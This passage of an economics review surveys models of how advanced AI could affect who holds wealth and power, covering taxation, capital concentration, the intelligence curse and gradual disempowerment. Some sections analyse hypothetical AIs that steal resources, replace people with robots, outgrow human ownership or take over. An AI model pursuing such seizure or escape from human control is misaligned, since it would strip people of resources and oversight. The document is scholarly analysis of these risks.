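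In Thompson's version, people produce only enough zinc for their own needs unless the AI pays them in advance. The AI can steal what little they have, ignore them or pay them. If ignoring them is worth 30 to the AI now and their zinc would be worth 50 on delivery, the AI pays them as long as it values later income at least 60% as much as income today. Thompson presents this as the bleakest case, though in his model people who are paid do better than people taxed by a ruler.

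The villagers' method works only for things that don't yet exist and that the stronger side can't produce itself. Land, metal ore and sunlight already exist. People could refuse to mine the zinc, but robots could mine it instead. Unlike a caravan, which had to move on, a power that stayed in the area could also force people to work.

### When a ruler would do better without the people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither escape the AI nor credibly punish it, and the AI cares too little about the future. These conditions leave out the possibility that the AI could use people's land and energy better than they do.

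His formula shows why this matters. He assumes that after a theft the AI earns less each year than it would have earned from taxes, because people stop producing. But if it could put robots on the land it had taken, its later income, s, might be higher. With 100 to seize and 25 a year from taxes, the patience needed to protect people rises as follows:

| Ruler's yearly income after taking everything | Ruler keeps taxing people if δ is at least |
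|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.94 |
| 25 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

At a 50% tax rate, people produce 50 a year and the ruler gets 25. Once the ruler can make more than 25 a year from the same land and energy using robots, it does better without the people, however patient it is. The robots don't need to be more productive than the people they replace. Robots that produced 30 after upkeep would be worse for the economy, but they would raise the ruler's income from 25 to 30.

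People could try to outbid the robots by paying a fixed yearly rent instead of a share. They would keep everything they produced beyond the rent, which would give them a reason to produce the full 100. If they needed 20 to live on, they could pay up to 80. Thompson says an AI might gain by committing itself to a fixed tax schedule or a limit on what it takes, but as Olson points out, nobody can make an absolute ruler keep such a promise. As robots improved, people would also have to offer more rent, until they kept only enough to survive, and eventually even that offer would be too low. Olson notes that hunting and gathering societies had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to be worth guarding.

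Patience could even make things worse for people. Suppose that replacing them with robots would cost a ruler 200, after counting everything it could seize, and would raise its income by 10 a year from the following year. If δ is 0.9, the extra income is worth 90 today, so the ruler leaves people where they are. If δ is 0.99, the extra income is worth 990, so the ruler replaces them. The long-lived AI that Thompson expects to rule moderately is therefore also the most willing to pay a large one-time cost to replace people permanently.

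Thompson answers part of this objection in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. He suggests that an AI might leave zinc mining to people and use its computing power to design spacecraft. That could be a reason to let people do the mining, but not to let them keep land or energy that the AI could use for something more valuable.

In his conclusion, Thompson says a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal from people, though it might harm them in other ways, such as through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But an AI that doesn't need human workers may still want the land people live on. It's also hard to see what people could pay with, because the AI could take anything they owned and wouldn't need anything they could make. Greater harm would make people more willing to pay but wouldn't give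 them anything more to offer. Thompson's model is therefore much more reassuring about a power that needs what people produce than about one that could replace them.

### The cost of fighting

Taking things by force uses up resources and carries risks even if the victims produce nothing. Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, argues that even a very powerful AI would usually do better by compromising than by going to war. A war destroys resources and might end in defeat, and an AI that needs allies for a takeover risks someone exposing the plan. If the law let AIs own property and earn wages, an AI that wanted paperclips could get a job and buy them, and a more capable AI would earn more.

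Barnett expects people in such a world to live on investments and government support, much as pensioners do now. Younger people could overpower pensioners and take their savings, but they don't. He argues that AIs would have similar reasons for restraint, because they would rely on property rights in dealing with one another and each generation would expect newer models to overtake it. An AI that helped make it customary to rob the obsolete might later be robbed itself.

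Unlike Thompson's argument, this one doesn't depend on people producing anything useful, so full automation doesn't defeat it. But it assumes many AIs of roughly similar power. A single dominant AI, or a government that controlled all the AIs, would have no equals and so would not need property law to protect it from them. AIs might also find a way to protect one another's property without protecting people's. Pensioners have votes and families, and the young have a reason to protect pensioners' property because they expect to be old one day. AIs would not have that reason to protect people's property, since they don't expect to become human.

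Compromise can also leave people much worse off than before. Suppose everything in the world is worth 1,000 to an AI, and people own 300 of that. If the AI were certain to win a war but would lose 20 fighting it, it would end up with 980, so it would reject any settlement that left people with more than 20. Peace would be better than war for both sides, but people would still lose at least 280. The two sides might also fail to reach an agreement. *Will AI and humanity go to war* argues that misjudging the other side's strength and being unable to trust its promises, two standard causes of war, are especially likely between AI and people.

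### An AI that could not control its own agents

An AI would first have to acquire the power to take things, which might endanger the AI itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models a world in which the strong can take whatever they want from the weak. In the model, a new AI wants to make paperclips but starts with no power. If it could gain power directly and easily enough, it would keep doing so until it could take everything.

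Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in gaining power. Such an AI would become stronger than its creator and would use all available resources to gain more power, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI would foresee this and not create it. It could still safely create AIs that researched better ways of making paperclips, because they would not be strong enough to rob it. The paperclip AI would therefore have to get its zinc through voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off.

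Gans argues that even if the paperclip AI designed its agent to hand over whatever it seized, the agent might keep using resources to gain more power, because it could never be certain it had enough. He is less sure about an AI that could improve itself while keeping its original goals, because it would not need a separate agent and the danger would return. He can't settle whether such an AI is possible, and he does not offer his result as a reason for complacency. Thompson assumes that his AI is strong enough to control any agents it creates, so this kind of restraint does not apply to it.

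The argument also barely applies to groups of humans who control an AI. A company or state whose AI reliably followed orders could use it to gain power without fearing that it would rebel. Even if the AI were unreliable, its owners might take the risk, especially if they feared that a rival would do so first. Gans's own story begins with a person switching on an AI that they may not be able to control, and Gans expects the AI to avoid the same mistake.

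## The view that ownership will decide who gains

Suppose many people and companies own AI and robots, no single group is in control, and nobody takes anything by force. Governments and courts still enforce property law, AIs follow their owners' instructions, and machines can do all the work production needs. Nearly all income would then go to the people who own the machines. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that almost everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when machines became able to do all the work, or to their heirs.

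The argument builds on the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next. He argued that rich people save more than poor people and earn higher returns, so their fortunes grow faster until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks them up. Trammell and Patel think this claim has been false so far but will probably become true.

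### Why saving by the rich has raised wages

Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to the owners of oases in a desert. Suppose there are ten wells and each earns its owner 100 a year. An owner who digs a second well earns more. But if every owner does the same, water becomes so plentiful that each of the twenty wells might earn only 40. The owners' combined income then falls from 1,000 to 800, and the people who buy water gain.

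Machines have worked like this because they need people to operate them. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As hammers pile up, their owners earn less from each one and compete harder for workers, which raises wages. Economists measure the strength of this effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms increase machines per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. For small changes:

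% change in (capital income ÷ wages) = (1 − 1/σ) × % change in (machines ÷ workers)

If σ, which measures how easily machines replace workers, is 0.5, having 10% more machines per worker cuts owners' income by about 10% relative to wages. If σ is 2, it raises owners' relative income by about 5%. Piketty's account of the past holds only if σ is above 1. A review cited by Trammell and Patel, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that machines do not replace workers that easily, at least in the United States.

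They also point out that inventors mostly look for ways to save labour. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same job equally well, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. The effort firms put into saving labour suggests that labour is what limits production.

The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% for centuries. Recent American figures are higher, which might mean the correction is already weakening. But economists disagree about the measurements. Imas told Patel about research that found no fall in the labour share when the accounting rules are kept constant.

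Full automation would end the correction, because an extra robot would no longer need an extra person to run it. Robots would stay useful as their numbers grew, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might still be high in absolute terms, even as their share of income shrank. Whether they would be depends on the limits on wages discussed earlier.

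The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that the capital share could rise a lot but doubts that it would approach 100%. People build another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so an AI chip might lose 30% of its value in a year. If savers also want 3% for waiting, the chip has to earn 33% a year. For the capital share to approach 100%, new machines would have to keep earning that much forever, however many already existed. If they ever earned less, accumulation would stop, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

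If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 20%, output would have to triple to keep their total pay the same. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell expects the labour share to approach zero eventually. He adds that even if it didn't, a few top entertainers might earn most of the income from labour, which would not help the typical worker.

### Who owns capital now

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of these shares and the poorer half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

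If everyone owned the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality could rise even further because poorer people tend to own assets that would gain less from automation. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Much of a city home's value comes from being near other people, which might matter less when nobody commutes to work. The land under a house could become valuable, but there usually isn't much of it, whereas the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

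The fastest-growing companies may also be closed to ordinary savers. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in secret technology, which small investors can't assess and the company doesn't want to reveal. Extreme inequality would make this worse, because companies sell shares to the public to raise money, and the public would have little to invest.

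Owning shares in AI companies might not be enough either. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who shipped goods, and relatively little went to the railways' owners. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says the computing and internet revolutions failed to enrich IBM and Yahoo. He thinks a fund that holds the whole stock market is safer than trying to pick the winners.

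### How fortunes would drift apart

A small difference in saving could matter more than the work people do. Suppose three families each own $100,000 worth of machines, which return 20% a year, and have no other income. One saves half of its return, so its wealth grows by 10% a year. Another saves a quarter, so its wealth grows by 5% a year. The third saves nothing, so its wealth stays at $100,000.

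| Part of return saved | Wealth after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $1.08 million | $11.7 million | $1.38 billion |
| A quarter | $339,000 | $1.15 million | $13.2 million |
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The two saving families start equally rich, but after 50 years the thriftier one is ten times as rich as the other, and after 100 years it is about a hundred times as rich. It spends $10,000 in the first year while the other spends $15,000, but within nine years it is spending more as well as saving more. In today's economy, so much saving would drive down the return on machines and raise the wages of people who owned none, but after full automation it would do neither.

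Richer families may also earn higher returns, because they can hire better advisers and invest in private companies. If two equally rich families each saved half of their returns, but one earned 24% a year and the other 20%, the first would be about two and a half times as rich as the second after 50 years.

Large fortunes have often been broken up when heirs spent them or divided them among many children. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth. But a fortune growing at 10% a year would multiply about 300-fold in 60 years, so each grandchild could still end up richer than the tycoon. Trammell and Patel also expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. New entrepreneurs would no longer challenge established fortunes, because AIs would start the companies and the AIs' owners would collect the profits.

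People who began with nothing could still share in the gains if they had some income to invest. Alexander imagines everyone receiving $50,000 a year from the government while investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million a year later. He suggests that the largest gaps might eventually be between people who were alive at the start and people born centuries later. These returns are extreme, but the example shows how valuable even a modest payment could be if people received it early and could invest it.

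### Why poor countries would stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Poor countries have many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and methods can raise output quickly. For example, a sewing machine adds more output in a town where people sew by hand than in one where every tailor already has two.

Full automation would remove this advantage, because machines could run without the workers that poor countries have in abundance. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000. If both earn the same return and save the same share of it, the first will stay 20 times as rich as the second, even if both grow so fast that children in the poorer country have far more than their parents did.

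Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share of world income would probably stay small for a long time. Countries also don't always own the resources in their territory. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's, for example.

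Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe what could happen if foreigners owned a country's robots and AI. The highest incomes would go abroad, so inequality among residents would fall, but only because the country as a whole had less income. Even if the government redistributed everything its citizens earned, they would still be poor unless it could tax the foreign owners or other countries sent money.

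### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They think democracies might find this easier to justify than high taxes are today. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage work and enterprise, but machines would work without that incentive. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

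The tax would slow growth by discouraging saving, which by then would be the main source of growth. Taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones might do less damage. People seem to care less about what their heirs will receive than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they had expected to live long enough to spend.

A harder problem is that owners can invest elsewhere. They can let a factory wear out and build the next one in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. A shortage of skilled workers would no longer keep investors out of remote places, and they might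 even build in international waters or in space.

Tax havens are now fairly easy to pressure because their economies are small. After a 2010 law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States, Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore want nearly every country to agree on a tax, but they don't expect this to be easy. AI might help by detecting cheating quickly and making threats of punishment more credible.

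Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax on capital income could hurt the people it was supposed to help, because savers can avoid it without a tax haven by spending their money instead of investing it. If savers want a 4% return after tax and governments take half of what capital earns, machines have to earn 8%. Savers would build fewer machines until machines were scarce enough to earn that much, and workers with fewer machines would produce less and earn lower wages.

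This objection is serious for the decades when most people still live on wages, but weaker after full automation, when workers would have little pay to lose. It also depends on savers insisting on a fixed return. If machines became more expensive to build as investment grew, their owners would bear part of the tax.

In *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) suggest that governments unsure whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive should tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when they rise. In their model, a fixed tax designed for one of these situations does great harm in the other. Their rule could help during the transition, but protecting wages does little for people once wages are a tiny part of income.

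### Which taxes would still raise money

Most governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise as a fraction of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when the capital share is 40%, and less than 10% when it is 90%. The United States collects about 25% of its output in all taxes combined. In this example, a wage tax could not raise that much once the capital share passed about 71%, so governments could face a crisis long before full automation.

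Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on a consumption tax while people do most of the spending. Suppose the tax doubles all prices. Someone with $1 million can buy goods that would have cost $500,000 without the tax. If they invest until they have $2 million, they can buy twice as much. The tax takes half whether they spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. A tax on investment returns does, because people can avoid it by spending their money at once. If the government shared the revenue equally, a high enough consumption tax could bring rich and poor people's spending close together, even if a few families still owned nearly everything.

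In practice, people would hide purchases or produce more for themselves. An owner whose own robots built him a house might have no purchase to report. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore also tax monopoly profits and things whose supply nobody can increase, such as land, radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Such taxes do not reduce production, and landowners can't move their land abroad. But income from natural resources is only about 5% of all income, so taxing it could pay for some public services but would not do much to reduce extreme inequality.

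Trammell and Patel prefer to tax capital directly because a consumption tax can leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, in the same hands. Rich people might also put off spending until a friendlier government cut the rate.

A consumption tax would eventually miss most of the economy if AIs used most of the economy's output for their own purposes, or if a few owners had all they wanted and reinvested the rest. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. With different assumptions about how willing people are to wait, the best tax rate is about 11%.

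Suppose AI capital worth 100 grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% annual tax on its total value takes 4.8 in the first year and leaves 115.2 to keep growing. An 11% tax takes 13.2 and leaves 106.8. The higher tax pays people more in each of the first 14 years and less in every year after that.

| What governments tax | While people do most of the spending | Once AIs or a few owners absorb most output |
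|---|---|---|
| Wages | Raises less as the labour share falls | Raises almost nothing |
| Consumption, including AI services sold to the public | Main source of revenue | Misses most of the economy |
| Land, radio frequencies and monopoly profits | Useful addition | Useful addition |
| Compute, robots and other capital | Secondary source | Main source of revenue |

The distinction between AI services and AI equipment matters for some popular proposals. A "token tax" charges for the text or images that an AI produces. Korinek and Lockwood think it works well as a consumption tax if only the final customer pays it. Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to become useless for reducing inequality, because copying AI software is so cheap that most income will go to owners of the scarce chips and robots that run it.

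Growiec and colleagues survey these policies using a simple mathematical framework and don't try to predict how large the effects would be. They favour either giving everyone a stake in capital or taxing capital and paying everyone an equal income. If one person earns 100 from capital and another earns nothing, a 50% tax, with the revenue shared equally, leaves them with 75 and 25. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a tax on capital. But their framework leaves out most of the ways taxes affect saving. Those effects are Korinek and Lockwood's main reason for preferring a consumption tax, so the framework doesn't show which tax is better.

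### Whether property claims would survive

All these proposals assume that people can collect the income from what they own and that governments can tax it. *AI and the Human Condition*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, questions whether AI this powerful would coexist with human control and property law much as it was in 2025. Shareholders' rights depend on enforcement, and a company that controlled the most capable AI, including the machines that would have to enforce a court's ruling, might be able to ignore its shareholders.

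Trammell and Patel set out to explore what follows from Piketty's model once AI can replace labour. They acknowledge that a ruling elite with a robot army might not need popular support, and suggest that ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to cause damage. Their argument about inequality is convincing given its assumptions, but shareholders can't take it as assurance that those assumptions will hold.

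People could also lose control of the economy without anyone breaking the law. If AIs could own property, they might reinvest everything they earned, because they need no food or housing. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, AIs own 1%, and both earn a 20% return each year. If people save a quarter of their return and AIs save all of theirs, then after 50 years people would be about 11 times as rich as before but would own only 11% of the total. Trammell and Patel expect patient families to own nearly everything, but the same reasoning suggests that patient AIs would overtake those families.

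A reader commenting on their essay gives another reason to expect this. New kinds of capital would appear too quickly for human investors to track, while AIs would know which were worth buying. Keeping ownership with humans might therefore require a law against AIs owning property, and someone able to enforce it.

Growiec and colleagues describe a similar future in which AIs respect human property and build up their own capital alongside it. People's share of the economy gradually shrinks towards nothing, though they can keep what they have. But the two economies might compete for the same land, energy and minerals. A sufficiently capable AI could then take all the capital. Redistribution policies would no longer matter, because the AI would decide what income people received, if any.

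Alexander also thinks AI might change society so much that "normal property relations will lose all meaning". This need not hurt people without property, since a benevolent AI might reduce inequality. He considers it fairly likely that governments will keep control and tax large fortunes enough to stop them from growing faster than the economy. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls a future in which a few owners capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for everyone. He jokes that even in that future, the pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give away 10% of his wealth would leave everyone with at least a moon. That depends on the owners' generosity, which a legal right to a share was supposed to make unnecessary.

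Only a government stronger than the owners could tax them, and it could also take the savings of ordinary shareholders. Whether those savings were safe would depend on who controlled the government and whose orders the most capable AIs followed. Alexander suggests that governments check whom companies have told their AIs to obey when the company and the government disagree. He thinks governments could easily persuade companies to change such an instruction now.

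## The view that a self-sufficient group has no reason to share

A government strong enough to tax the owners of AI would still need a reason to spend the money on its people. In the online essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments have mostly done so out of self-interest, and that AI could remove that incentive.

### Why states and companies invest in people

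Drago and Laine argue that large organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the leaders' hold on power. A state funded by income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Silicon Valley technology companies gave employees free gourmet meals and did their laundry because unhappy engineers could leave for a competitor.

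Suppose a state spends $150,000 educating a child, who then earns $600,000 more over a lifetime. If the state takes a third of that in tax, it gets back $200,000 and comes out $50,000 ahead. Now suppose AI does most jobs so cheaply that the same education adds only $60,000 to lifetime earnings. The state gets back $20,000 and loses $130,000. A state that cared only about revenue would stop paying for the education, though one that cared about children might continue.

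Drago and Laine compare this to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil rather than taxes on its people's work. AI resembles oil in that it takes enormous capital to develop, a few organisations control it, and it can earn money without many workers. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people.

People who hold this view expect AI to weaken the incentive to share wealth more than oil does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and it has a reason to develop other industries because its oil may run out. AI and robots could do the work of administrators and soldiers, and the supply of AI would keep growing.

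Some people reply that parents will always want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine agree that they probably will, but ask who would pay for the school. The parents would have no wages, and the state would gain nothing from educated workers. The same problem affects any job that depends on ordinary people's spending or on public money.

Governments might also find generosity risky. A state that spent its AI revenue on its citizens would have less to spend on its army and AI, and could fall behind a harsher rival. Drago and Laine give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many infantry, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Rulers who depended on mass armies had to treat more people as valuable.

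### Objections to the intelligence curse

Oil states have treated their people very differently, so the comparison with oil can't show whether a group that controls superintelligent AI would share the gains. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can counteract an incentive for a long time, and claim only that incentives tend to outweigh them in the long run.

The claim that powerful actors do not care about people "out of the goodness of their heart" goes too far. Many governments pay for the care of severely disabled people who will never pay much tax. This is some evidence of goodwill, though goodwill is hard to separate from self-interest here because disabled people and their relatives can vote.

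Readers raised other objections when *The Intelligence Curse* appeared on the forum LessWrong. One argued that an AI able to run the whole economy could also build weapons, and that people would probably lose control of it, so unemployment was the wrong thing to worry about. The reply was that people might keep control for some time, during which states could fight one another with dangerous AIs and have little reason to protect civilians.

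Another reader thought that economic pressure works slowly and that AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying would do the damage first. The essayists answered that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks, and acknowledged that they had covered propaganda only briefly. Their answer is convincing about coups, because a general strike can defeat a coup only if the economy needs the strikers.

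### Institutions that might stop serving anyone

Drago and Laine expect people to remain in charge of states and companies, at least for a while. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the people in charge could lose control, without any AI planning to take it. Companies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they couldn't function without human work and thought. As AI gets better at both, these institutions could run without people and slowly stop serving them.

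Suppose a government lets AI draft its tax rules because the drafts are better and quicker. After a few years, no official can check them. AI-run companies lobby for weaker regulation of AI, and voters learn about the issue from articles that AI has written. Each decision looks sensible to whoever makes it, but together they leave people with less influence over the economy, politics and culture. A loss in one area makes it harder to resist losses in the others.

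Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, doubts that everyone would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that somebody has to own the machines. If AIs can't own property, all income still goes to humans, though perhaps to very few. If AIs do earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials.

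Davidson also asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could fail to notice that they were losing control. If their AIs were aligned, meaning that they reliably did what people wanted, the leaders could ask them for an honest warning and then agree on a response, which would require coordinating only a few dozen people. He guesses that either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than aligned AI leaving all of humanity powerless.

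Kulveit replied that a person can keep formal power after losing real power. Medieval kings had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. Today's king has almost no such power, though Britain's tax authority still collects money in his name. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to Louis XVI in France.

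The history of the monarchy supports Kulveit's point that titles can outlast power, but it also suggests that powerful people usually notice what they are losing and fight for it. Davidson's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's leaders would drift into powerlessness. It is much less reassuring for everyone else, because he agrees that once citizens' work has no economic value, states lose an incentive to put their interests first.

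Davidson thinks a slow loss of power would at least give people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also criticises accounts in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. If people expected AI to make them powerless, they might organise against it long before it could, and the conflict could change how AI developed.

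This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that opponents would win. They would have to succeed before AI made them replaceable.

### Why automation might weaken democracy

Voting could protect people who have no economic leverage, but Garfinkel (2021) argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that voting rights may themselves depend on that leverage. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about 200. Garfinkel uses a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from what voters want, or a lot to fear from refusing them.

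Industrialisation changed both. In farming societies most wealth was land, which poor people could easily divide among themselves. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from some things voters wanted, such as public schools, because they needed educated workers. Refusing voters became more dangerous too. Workers lived close together in cities and could gather in large crowds, armies needed ordinary men to fight, and unrest in one place could disrupt production in many others.

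Full automation would reverse most of this. Elites would gain nothing from educating workers, and strikes and refusals to serve in the army would put little pressure on them. They would also have little to fear from protests if machines could suppress them. Democracy would cost elites more, because a large population living on government payments might vote for much more redistribution, and taking wealth from the owners of machines would disrupt production less than it does today. Garfinkel thinks a major decline of democracy is more likely than not over the next few centuries. Von Knebel, in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise argues that modern democracy rests on unusual conditions that may not last.

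The historical part of the argument is weak on its own. Some trends, such as witch-hunting in early modern Europe, disappeared after a couple of centuries, but the spread of Christianity and Islam has not reversed in well over a thousand years. Garfinkel mentions both kinds but doesn't count how many there are of each. He also says Acemoglu and Robinson's theory leaves out culture and can't explain many cases.

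The theory is better at explaining why elites gave people the vote than how elites would take it back. Where voters already choose the government, and the government controls the army and can tax AI companies, voters could vote themselves a share of the gains before their work lost its value. They would keep that share as long as the people or machines that enforce the law obeyed the winner of an election.

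### How much dependence is enough

Drago and Laine, Kulveit, and Garfinkel all expect people to lose protection as those in charge need them less. None of them calculates how much need is enough to keep people protected. Mohseni does this with a simple model in which people get a share x of one unit of resources and the stronger side, usually an AI, keeps 1 − x.

The stronger side's capability, κ, is how much it can produce from one unit of resources with people's help. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that output it could still produce without them. θ ranges from 0, where it can produce nothing alone, to 1, where it doesn't need people. People cooperate only if they get enough to stay healthy, trained and productive.

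People's well-being depends on their share and on how much they can do with it:

well-being = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is the productivity of resources in people's hands. Before AI, people have everything, so x is 1, and Mohseni sets s at 1 as well. This gives a baseline well-being of about 0.632. Well-being can't rise above 1, however rich people become. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. Mohseni calls this necessary share x_h, which here is 0.1.

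Suppose the stronger side doesn't care about people. If it gives them x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces κθ. It gains from cooperating only if:

x < 1 − θ

Exchange can therefore keep people above their baseline only if 1 − θ exceeds both x_h and the share that keeps them productive. Capability cancels out of this condition, so greater output alone does not change it.

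| Independence (θ) | Most the stronger side would give | People's well-being at that share | Compared with the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 57% higher |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 37% higher |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | The same |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 38% lower |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing left |

The table assumes that people need a share of no more than 0.05 to stay productive. Exchange can work only while independence is below 0.9, so people could fall below their baseline while the stronger side still relied on them for a twentieth of its output. Comparative advantage is also of limited help to them, because it implies only that they add something to production, whereas in Mohseni's model they have to add more than it takes to keep them living as well as before.

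Being needed may not be enough either. Suppose a share of 0.05 keeps people productive, and they would lose half of their pre-AI well-being if negotiations failed. A stronger side that can dictate terms will offer them 0.05, even if it could produce nothing without them. Their well-being would then be 0.39, down from 0.63 before AI, but they accept because refusing would leave them with 0.32.

Mohseni gives an example in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise together, and people need a third of the resources to live as well as before. A deal that gives them this much remains possible until the AI can produce two-thirds of its output alone. But the deals they actually get fall below that level when the AI can produce only about a third alone. If several AIs competed for people's cooperation, people's share could rise to at most 1 − θ, where θ is the fraction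 of output an AI can produce alone, so competition would help less as independence rose.

Bargaining power also matters across a much wider range of cases. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Exchange could have left both sides better off than before in 62% of them, but bargaining achieved this in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely a good outcome is.

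Some very unequal partners in nature stay together for a long time, which seems to contradict this view. Mohseni answers that the stronger partner in these cases either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, small structures that descend from bacteria and perform essential chemical work. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, acquired another way to do that work and lost its mitochondria. Farm animals survive because farmers breed them, but most people would not want a similar relationship with an AI.

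### How much care a self-sufficient side would need

At full independence, people get a share only if the stronger side cares about them. Mohseni measures this care with α, which runs from 0 to 1. The stronger side gives a weight of α to people's well-being and 1 − α to its own output. Giving people x_h costs it κx_h of output and provides them with well-being of 0.632. It gains from doing this only if:

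α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × κx_h

Rearranging this gives the least care required:

α = κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

With x_h at 0.1 and κ at 10, the stronger side gives up 1 unit of output, and the least care required is 0.61, which means it must value a unit of people's well-being about 1.6 times as much as a unit of its own output. With κ at 1,000, it gives up 100 units for the same benefit to people, and the least care required rises to 0.99, which means it must value their well-being about 158 times as much.

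These figures are minimums for any kind of bargaining. A stronger side that sets all the terms needs to care more, because it decides separately on each additional bit of resources, and the last bit that people need to reach their baseline helps them less than the first. The required care is then 0.73 when κ is 10 and above 0.99 when κ is 1,000.

Mohseni warns that a particular value of α means little, because it depends on the units for output and well-being. His main claim is that the required care approaches 1 as capability grows. That claim depends on insatiable goals, meaning goals that more resources always advance. It also depends on how quickly people's needs shrink:

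| Capability (κ) | Least care if x_h stays at 0.1 | Least care if x_h falls as fast as κ rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

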